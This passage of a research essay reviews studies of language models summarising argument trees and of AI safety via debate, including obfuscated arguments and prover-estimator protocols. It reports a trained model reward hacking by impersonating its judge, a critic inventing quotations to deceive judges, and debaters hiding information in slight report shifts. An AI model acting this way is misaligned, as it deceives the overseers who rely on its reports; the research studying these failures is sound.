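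with cons only: w × (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…

with pros only: 1 − (1 − w)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Here c and p are the strengths of the individual cons and pros. An argument with both kinds of reply gets the average of the two results, and one without replies keeps its 0.5. The worry about shops has one unanswered con and falls to 0.25. The thesis gets the average of 0.375 and 0.75, or 0.56, which puts it at the top.

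Sanayei and colleagues tried six prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. The plainest only asked for the ranking. The most elaborate included three solved debates with the reasoning and the links written out. These are the average rank correlations with QuAD, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation:

| Debate | Arguments | Plain prompt | Three solved examples with reasoning |
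|---|---|---|---|
| Play, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Play, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Play, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |

With the better prompt, agreement was clearly lower in the two long acts, but three acts of one play are a small sample. Length also can't be the only difficulty, because the plain prompt did no better on DebatePedia's short debates than on the 39 arguments of act 1.

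The order of the arguments also mattered. When the researchers shuffled them in five random ways that kept the graph intact, Llama 3 70B's correlation under the best prompt fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had apparently relied on the flow of the conversation to infer which argument answered which. A generated tree has no such flow, and a program that prints it level by level puts most replies far from the claims they answer.

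Leaving the links in easily fixes that problem. Kialo debates already include them, so a model that reads one has an easier job than the models in this test. All four models are also old, and larger versions of Llama agreed with QuAD more than smaller ones did, so current models would probably score higher.

### A formal ranking is not the right answer

A higher score would mean only that a model ranks arguments more like QuAD does. In one of the test debates, about random breath tests for drivers, an argument in favour cites a US Centers for Disease Control finding that states with sobriety checkpoints had 20% fewer alcohol-related crashes. Somebody replied that repeat offenders are unlikely to be deterred, and nobody answered the reply, so QuAD gives the crash figures a strength of 0.25. The claim that random tests don't necessarily reduce drunk driving gets the highest strength in the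 debate, 0.75, because it has one supporting argument that nobody answered.

Many sensible readers would rank the crash figures higher, but a model that did so would score lower. The prompt asked the models to consider each argument's logical strength, which QuAD doesn't take into account. Four of the eight arguments in that debate also tie at 0.5 because nobody replied to them, while the models had to rank all eight without ties.

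Other formulas would give different results. Suppose the car-ban thesis has one unanswered pro, which raises its strength to 0.75, and then gains a con with five unanswered replies against it. Those replies reduce the con's strength to under 0.02, but QuAD still lowers the thesis to 0.62. The formula that ART and ArgLLM use lowers it only to 0.74.

Sanayei and colleagues chose QuAD partly because earlier research found that its principles match people's judgements of arguments well. That makes it a fair guide to what people find persuasive, but to test whether a model's verdicts are correct, researchers would need debates in which they already know who is right.

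### From batches to a single pass

A more basic problem with summaries used to be that the debate didn't fit into the model's memory. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) write that turning a Polis conversation into a report a mayor could use takes dozens of hours of human analysis. They tried to save those hours by using Claude to analyze the conversation from Bowling Green, Kentucky.

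The first version they used could process only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so they summarised the comments in batches and merged the results. The merged summary was vague. According to it, one group of residents "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which left their position unclear. A newer version had a limit of 100,000 tokens and could process the whole conversation at once. In its summary, one group wanted to treat addiction as a health issue and the other wanted harsher sentences for drug users. Small and colleagues considered the single pass far superior, though they judged this by reading the summaries, not by scoring them.

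Memory is now a much smaller obstacle. At 20 tokens a claim, the tree of 9,331 claims is under 200,000 tokens, and several current models accept a million. Only a tree about as large as the one with 335,923 claims, at nearly seven million tokens, would still have to be split into batches. But a model that can hold a whole debate may not use all of it.

### DeliberationBank: whose opinion gets into the summary

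The largest test of this is DeliberationBank, a dataset from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). The researchers collected written opinions from 3,000 people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, rated one summary and compared it with a second. They judged how well each summary represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it.

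The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these judgements and used it to score summaries by 18 models. The scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rose as the models received more opinions, then levelled off at about 100. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets. They may be right, or the first 100 people may already have made most of the points anyone would make about tipping.

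To test how well summaries represented minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. The summaries were less representative of those who said yes than of everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The larger gap equals roughly 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale people used.

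They also used embeddings to look for unusual opinions on all ten questions. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for opinions picked at random. Fewer than a tenth of the people in either kind of minority were in both. Someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha gave an unusual answer but didn't feel they were in a minority, while people who felt alone in their view often wrote much the same things as others.

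This is good evidence of a bias, but the gaps come from DeliberationJudge's scores, and it might give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. The comparison with random opinions doesn't rule that out.

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, early and late opinions fared about equally well when the researchers checked two models with up to 1,000 opinions, although the abstract on a Stanford website warns of bias from the order of the opinions. This doesn't contradict the result on shuffled debates, because separate opinions don't answer each other, whereas a reply in an argument tree makes little sense away from its target.

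When the researchers tried ordinary language models as judges, the models' correlation with people's judgements never exceeded 0.4 on any measure. DeliberationJudge averaged about 0.48, and the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.20. A perfect score was out of reach because each human judgement reflected one person's opinions. Even so, the low correlations are a reason to worry about using one model to check another's summaries.

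### When the summary drops one side

Leaving out a claim does more damage when summarising a debate than when summarising a collection of opinions, because the missing claim may have countered another one. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, looked for this effect in European Parliament debates from 2006 to 2008. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 link the arguments in each debate, and those in a summary of it, to the provisions under discussion, then compared each provision's strength in the two resulting graphs.

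| Text | Average share of pros, debate 1 | Average share of pros, debate 2 | Provisions within 0.1 of their original strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | 0.53 | 0.50 | |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.52 | 52% and 40% |
| Summary by Claude Haiku | 0.58 | 0.65 | 30% and 0% |

One provision called for the EU to continue a programme of better regulation. In the debate its strength was 0.47, which means slightly more opposition than support. Haiku's summary kept three arguments for it and one against, which raised the strength to 0.89. A reader would conclude that almost everybody agreed. Sonnet's summary kept five for and six against, with a strength of 0.54. A standard measure of similarity in meaning scored both models' summaries between 0.82 and 0.84, so it would not have revealed the shift in Haiku's.

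However, the strength test is too harsh on short summaries. Suppose 40 unanswered arguments support a provision and 20 oppose it, each with the starting strength of 0.2 that Cunningham and colleagues used. The combined strength of each side is then close to its maximum, and the provision's strength is 0.51. A summary that keeps six supporting and three opposing arguments has the same share of pros, but the provision's strength rises to 0.62, which is more than the allowed change of 0.1. This may be why Sonnet failed on about half of the provisions although it kept the share of pros almost unchanged. It is less likely to explain Haiku's result on the second debate, where the share of pros also changed.

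### Links back to claims, and a way to find the gaps

Someone who reads only the summary can't notice any of this. For example, if a summary of the car-ban debate includes the claim that shops would lose customers, the reader can't tell that the tree had a branch about customers on foot.

The usual remedy is to link the summary to the original claims. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool for searching comments from city council meetings. Each statement in its summaries links to the full text of a comment and to the moment in the recording when somebody said it, so readers can easily catch an invented or distorted comment. But a summary covers only ten retrieved comments, from collections of 734 and 1,484, and the links can't show what the other comments contain.

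*Towards Effective E-Participation of Citizens in the European Union* (2025) reports interviews with 11 people about AskThePublic, a chatbot that answers questions using responses to EU consultations, which it cites. All 11 questioned how it chose its sources. One wondered why, if 1,000 people had responded, the answer cited four seemingly random universities.

Finding omissions requires checking each claim against the summary. Small and colleagues suggested asking a model how well a summary represents each comment, then showing a human editor the comments with the lowest scores. Asking about one comment at a time seems sensible, because models have had trouble with the open question of what a text leaves out, which *AbsenceBench* (2025) examines. Small and colleagues gave an example of the display but reported no measurements of whether it improves summaries.

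A British government tool called Consult has had more testing. It drafts a list of themes for each question in a public consultation and assigns the responses to them, so a response can be counted without appearing in a summary. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Consult's assignments matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' matched each other. In an earlier trial for the Scottish Government, described in Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, Consult had an F1 of 0.76 against human reviewers, and the median review time was 23 seconds per response. At that speed, reviewing 87,738 responses would take about 560 hours.

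These are strong results for sorting, but a theme is coarser than a branch. A theme such as "Effects on shops" would contain both the worry about lost customers and the reply that defeats it. A summary of an argument tree would need to show how many claims each branch has, how many of them the summary uses, and which unused claims would change the verdict.

The people who wrote the claims can also check the summary. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments with the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts a statement for a small group from its members' written opinions, then revises it in response to their criticism. Members approved of the revised statements more than the first drafts. The first drafts gave minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revisions gave them more than that, so the critiques did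 bring neglected views back in. A tree generated by a program has no such members to notice when a summary drops a claim.

### Who checks the reader?

A second model can check the first model's output, but then the second model needs checking too. Cunningham and colleagues checked summaries using graphs that Claude Haiku had built, so they also tested Haiku. It correctly labelled 68% of a test set of argument pairs, while the human annotators who made that test set agreed with each other on only 77%.

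Several models can be more useful than one if people look at where they differ. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about the food that shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. On average, each model correctly identified which side a comment was on for 93% to 96% of a hand-labelled sample. But when the models described the main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments. When they had to choose from 17 arguments that experts had listed, all four agreed on 30%.

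Najera and colleagues propose sending people to the comments on which models disagree. With the experts' list, models came down on different sides or gave at least three different main arguments for 266 comments, so people could skip almost four-fifths of the reading. They warn, however, that the list hides disagreement instead of resolving it. Models can also agree on a wrong answer, which is a real danger when five of them tend to produce the same essay.

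The chain of checks has to end with something people have read themselves. They could test a model on trees small enough to read in full, then trust it with large ones. But it is doubtful that good results on small trees would carry over, since agreement with QuAD was already lower at 39 arguments than at 11.

People could also check a random sample of the large tree. If someone picks 100 of the 9,331 claims and finds that the summary covers all of them fairly, they can be 95% confident that it neglects fewer than about 3% of the claims in the tree. But 3% is still about 280 claims, and the verdict on the car ban may depend on just one of them, which a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including. AI debate tries to give the reader more help by providing an opponent who knows the tree and has a reason to point that claim out.

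## AI debate: judging one path instead of the whole tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game between two AI systems with a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. At the end, the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

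The game is mainly a way to train AI systems. A developer would reward a system for winning debates, hoping that honesty is the best way to win. After training, the system could answer questions without debating them. The whole approach depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say experiments have to test.

### Six claims out of 9,331

Nobody writes out the full tree of possible arguments. Suppose one system argues for the car ban and the other against it, and the arguments open to them are those in the generated tree of 9,331 claims. The judge might read only this:

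- Thesis: The city should ban private cars from its centre.
  - Con: Shops would lose customers.
    - Con: Most customers come on foot or by bus.
      - Con: On Saturdays most of them drive.
        - Con: That figure comes from a single car park.
          - Con: Counts at four other car parks gave the same result.

These six claims take two minutes to read, compared with 52 hours for the whole tree. The judge then looks at the four counts and rules for the ban's opponent if they show what the opponent claims.

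Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best first move depends on every game that could follow it, but one game between two strong players is good evidence about who had the better position, and an amateur can count the score. This works only if the players are strong. The generated tree has 7,776 paths from the thesis to a leaf, and one picked at random would give the judge almost no information.

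In AI debate, an opponent who wants to win chooses which branch to follow, and the judge rules on the last claim. On Kialo, visitors decide which branches grow, and under the formal rule a claim that nobody answers is justified by default. This comparison isn't from Irving and colleagues, who don't discuss argument platforms.

The path stays short because a debater needs to refute only one of the other side's points. This suits a mathematical proof better than an argument for a car ban, which usually rests on several moderate reasons. If the supporter mentions cleaner air, quieter streets and faster ambulances, and the opponent shows that ambulances wouldn't be faster, the other two reasons might still be enough to justify the ban.

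Irving and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. One debater could also summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations simply add up, but aren't sure about other cases.

Their only formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw just a few pixels. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest program and a lying one each named a digit and then took turns revealing real pixels. The honest one won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

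The comparison is imperfect because the judge chose among ten digits without the debate and between two with it. The liar, however, could use whichever of the nine false digits worked best. The liar also had to commit to a digit in advance, and without that rule the honest program's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

### When nobody can find the false branch

A single path is useful only if the honest debater can tell which branch is false. Irving and colleagues give counting prime numbers as an example where this is easy in principle. Suppose a debater claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The debater must also say how many are below 500, which fixes the number above 500. At least one of the two figures has to be wrong, and the opponent points to it. After about ten halvings only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime.

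The opponent can do this because it can count the primes in each half. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power can always find the false branch, but real debaters can't always do so. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes tests in which people debated physics problems. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument.

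Suppose a dishonest debater claims that no street in the city centre would lose more than a tenth of its trade, and splits this into 100 subclaims, one for each street. Ninety-nine are true and one is false. The honest opponent knows from similar cities that some street would do worse, but not which one. If the opponent picks a street at random, it finds the false subclaim one time in 100. The dishonest debater wins the other 99 times, so training rewards the lie. The opponent would need 69 debates to have an even chance of finding the false subclaim at least once.

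Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none and split the claim into two parts, that no factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. If the opponent could reliably tell which part is false, it could factor the number.

They also give a general recipe in which the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise, argues from it, and repeats. In their version for formal logic, two rounds produce four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Seven rounds would produce 128 claims.

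The judge can't simply reject long arguments in which nobody has found a mistake, because honest arguments can look the same, and a dishonest critic can insist that a sound proof must contain an error somewhere. In Barnes and Christiano's examples of honest arguments, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw when the argument is wrong, either because it is small or because it would have to contain many errors to be wrong.

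*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. The judge reads only a little of the argument tree, but the debaters have to write out the whole tree in steps a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

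### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a protocol that gives the critic an easier job. The critic, called the estimator, doesn't have to find the false subclaim. It only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The other debater, the prover, has to show that those probabilities are wrong. The full paper is by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and the protocol works like this:

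1. The prover states whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too low, too high or about right, then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The protocol works out what these new probabilities imply for the main claim. The prover gains if they differ from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction it predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
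5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the main claim.
6. In the last round, a person's judgement of the remaining claim takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

In the example with 100 streets, the estimator can say that the main claim is almost certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each subclaim has a 99% chance of being true. These statements are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them and has to pick a street. If it bets that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false, so its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. To gain on average, it would need to predict better than the estimator which subclaim is false.

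Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep the prover's average score low, however the prover splits its claims. They also proved that an honest prover can beat any estimator if the prover can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable.

The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the verdict on the main claim has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the verdict goes with the majority. Critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to change the verdict, so ρ is 4. The claim about the streets needs all 100 subclaims to be true. A 1% risk for each can add up to certain failure, so ρ is 100.

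A low ρ matters because the honest prover's guaranteed average score is 1/ρ^(d+1) for a tree of depth d. At a depth of five, this is about 1 in 4,000 when ρ is 4 and one in a trillion when ρ is 100, which is useless for training. Even if every street really would keep its trade, an honest prover couldn't rely on splitting the claim this way and would have to find a less fragile argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones.

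Another problem is that the general guarantee is practical only for short lists of subclaims. The proven upper limit on the computing an estimator may need grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each step. That factor is 128 for two subclaims, about 1.6 million for six and about 10^92 for 100. In the street example, a simple guess is enough.

The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the original proof that came from its definition of stability. In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems fair, because the protocol stops a liar from benefiting from such arguments but doesn't help an honest debater whose only good argument is fragile.

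Training models with the protocol can also fail. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used it to train language models on questions about long texts. The training failed even though they designed the rewards to match the theory. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn, and don't think scale alone explains the failure.

### How much the judge has to read

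In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum a judge has to inspect. In their method, one debater writes down the result of every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. If there are s steps with two inputs each, the judge reads log₂(s) bits to identify the step and three more for its result and inputs. For a million steps, that is 23 bits.

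For any problem a debate can settle, the judge provably needs to inspect only an amount that grows roughly with the logarithm of the problem's size. If the answer depends on every part of the input, the judge can't settle the debate by inspecting much less.

The same method could check a formal verdict on the generated tree, though the paper doesn't apply it to argument trees. One debater would mark each of the 9,331 claims as justified or not, and the other would name a claim whose mark doesn't fit the marks of its six replies. The judge would read 21 bits, 14 to locate the claim and seven for the marks on it and its replies. This would check only whether the first debater applied the rule correctly. Claims without replies would still count as justified by default, and the judge would learn nothing about how people get to the shops.

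Bits are also a poor measure of a person's time, because a yes-or-no question, such as whether four car park counts support a figure for Saturday shoppers, could take an afternoon to answer. The proofs assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, so they don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its protocol, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent can then choose a subclaim to continue with, or win immediately by showing that the split is too sensitive to small errors.

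Their example is a claim that holds if most published papers support it. If a debater falsely says that two-thirds of the papers do, at least a quarter of the papers counted as supporting must be wrong or misdescribed. The opponent can pick one of these supposedly supporting papers at random and has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie. If the debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse the majority and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol forbids such arguments.

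Each debate has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a lie, where d is the number of levels. With 99 papers at each step, a ρ of 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, while the full tree would have 970,299 claims on its last level. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judges only by asking them questions and using their answers.

Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee. It works only on average, and the estimator's best strategy can depend on the prover's in complicated ways.

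Li and colleagues' measure, ρ, helps explain why the formal verdicts on Kialo debates are so fragile, though they don't discuss Kialo themselves. Under the rule that Boschi and colleagues used, a claim with six replies is justified only if all six are harmless, so ρ is 6. If the only error lay at the end of a chain of five pros, a debate might have just a 1 in 7,776 chance of finding it, no better than picking a leaf at random. Boschi and colleagues proposed a majority rule instead. Under that rule, if all six replies were favourable, three would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ would be 2 and the chance over five levels would be at least 1 in 32. If only four were favourable, ρ would be 4 and the chance 1 in 1,024.

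### True claims that serve another purpose

A debater who wins with true claims can still choose which ones to use. Suppose the supporter of the car ban could prove its point with pollution figures from any of ten districts, but always picks districts run by the mayor's rival. The judge may reach the right verdict on the ban but also think less of the rival.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed this freedom in a version of doubly-efficient debate. One debater reports a probability at each step, and the judge rejects a report only if the opponent challenges it and it is wrong by more than a small margin. The debater can therefore shift its reports slightly to convey information about a question nobody asked. The total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the small shifts hardly affect the debater's chance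 of winning.

Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also check whether the errors over several recent rounds lean the same way. This reduces the opportunity but doesn't remove it, and it gives the judge more work. They analyze numerical reports rather than written arguments, but selection is probably easier to hide in writing. A reader of the whole tree could notice that the other districts were missing, but a judge who sees only six claims has nothing to compare them with.

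### Human and model judges in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people who were not experts on the topics. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The study mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

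| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% (not significant) |
| Several judges, weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

A gain of 16 points from a few minutes' reading is encouraging, but judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, and guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people in which the number of correct answers rose from 38 to 53. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the change on those questions was too uncertain to support that conclusion.

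Results for model judges were mixed, despite the paper's title. When not told to start from a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. When similar judges discussed the answer as a panel, a minority that started with the right belief gave up its answer more often than a mistaken minority corrected its own.

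Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, obtained better results with model judges. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. They scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

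| Debater | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated the critic's opinion as testimony and checked the solution less often than it did without a critic. Elasky and colleagues call this pattern a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They later added mathematics problems, and in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) they report that debate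 helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. Carro and colleagues made one debater defend a false statement, while the critic in the other study could simply agree with a correct solution. A judge can also test a program or a puzzle solution step by step, which is much harder with a claim about the history of aviation. And the model judges in the first study were right about 85% of the time before reading anything, so a persuasive opponent could easily lower their accuracy.

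Neither study trained the debaters, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did. It trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell.

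With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic wasn't especially honest, though. The judge favoured long critiques, so the critic won almost every debate by writing at length until the researchers limited its word count. Even with limits, it rarely conceded by the end of training. It invented quotations when debating before a weakened judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly deceived the judge.

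The value of longer debates is also disputed. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique brought most of the benefit and rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the training experiment, the rebuttal helped the weakened judge but made no difference to the standard judge. A judge who can check the answer probably only needs to know where to look, while a less able judge also needs help with the critique.

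These debates were also very short, and the model judges in the programming, logic and mathematics experiments could see the complete solution. None of the debates tested whether a debater can lead a judge down several levels to one false subclaim among thousands, which is the main promise of the 2018 proposal. Even a good result would be only part of the case for trusting a system trained this way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) adds that the system must stay honest after deployment and that its users must be able to tolerate some errors.

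### Repeats, long lists and unread branches

A path of six claims leaves little room for repetition, but Barnes and Christiano still encountered it. When their rules let a random debater choose the branch, a dishonest one could ask the same question every time its turn came, and the debate might never end. They solved this by deducting a small part of a debater's score for choosing a branch.

Repeats could do more harm in a list of subclaims. The papers on debate don't examine this, but it follows from how the protocols count evidence. Suppose a debater lists 20 findings for the ban and 10 against it, but 15 of the 20 reword one accurate survey. There are then only six distinct findings for the ban and ten against. Every item is true, so no path leads to a false claim, and the large apparent majority makes the argument look stable.

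The opponent would have to challenge the list itself, for example by showing the judge two items that make the same point. Checking one pair is much less work than checking all 435, but it helps only if the rules penalise repetition.

Debate works well for long lists when the question is which option is best. In Irving and colleagues' example of choosing a holiday, if one debater suggests Alaska, the other has an incentive to name the best alternative, so the judge compares two places rather than hundreds. The city's question about traffic could work the same way, with one debater proposing a ban and the other a charge, whereas Klein's deliberation map would list every proposal. Long lists are still a problem for debate when every item has to be true, because one error defeats the claim and may be impossible to find.

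Most branches stay unread, as on Kialo. The judge in the car-ban debate sees only 6 of the 9,331 claims. If a strong opponent leaves a branch alone, that is some evidence that the branch is sound, whereas an unanswered claim on Kialo may have had no readers. But the judge can't tell whether the branch has no flaw or has one that the opponent missed.

Using two copies of the same model makes this worse. Irving and colleagues recommend it because it keeps the debaters equally strong, but copies probably also overlook the same things. In *Argument Collapse*, even five different models mostly gave the same main argument. If neither debater thinks of the customer who can't take a table home on the bus, that objection won't appear on any path, however many debates they hold. The city could reduce the risk by giving both debaters the residents' arguments first and using models from different developers.
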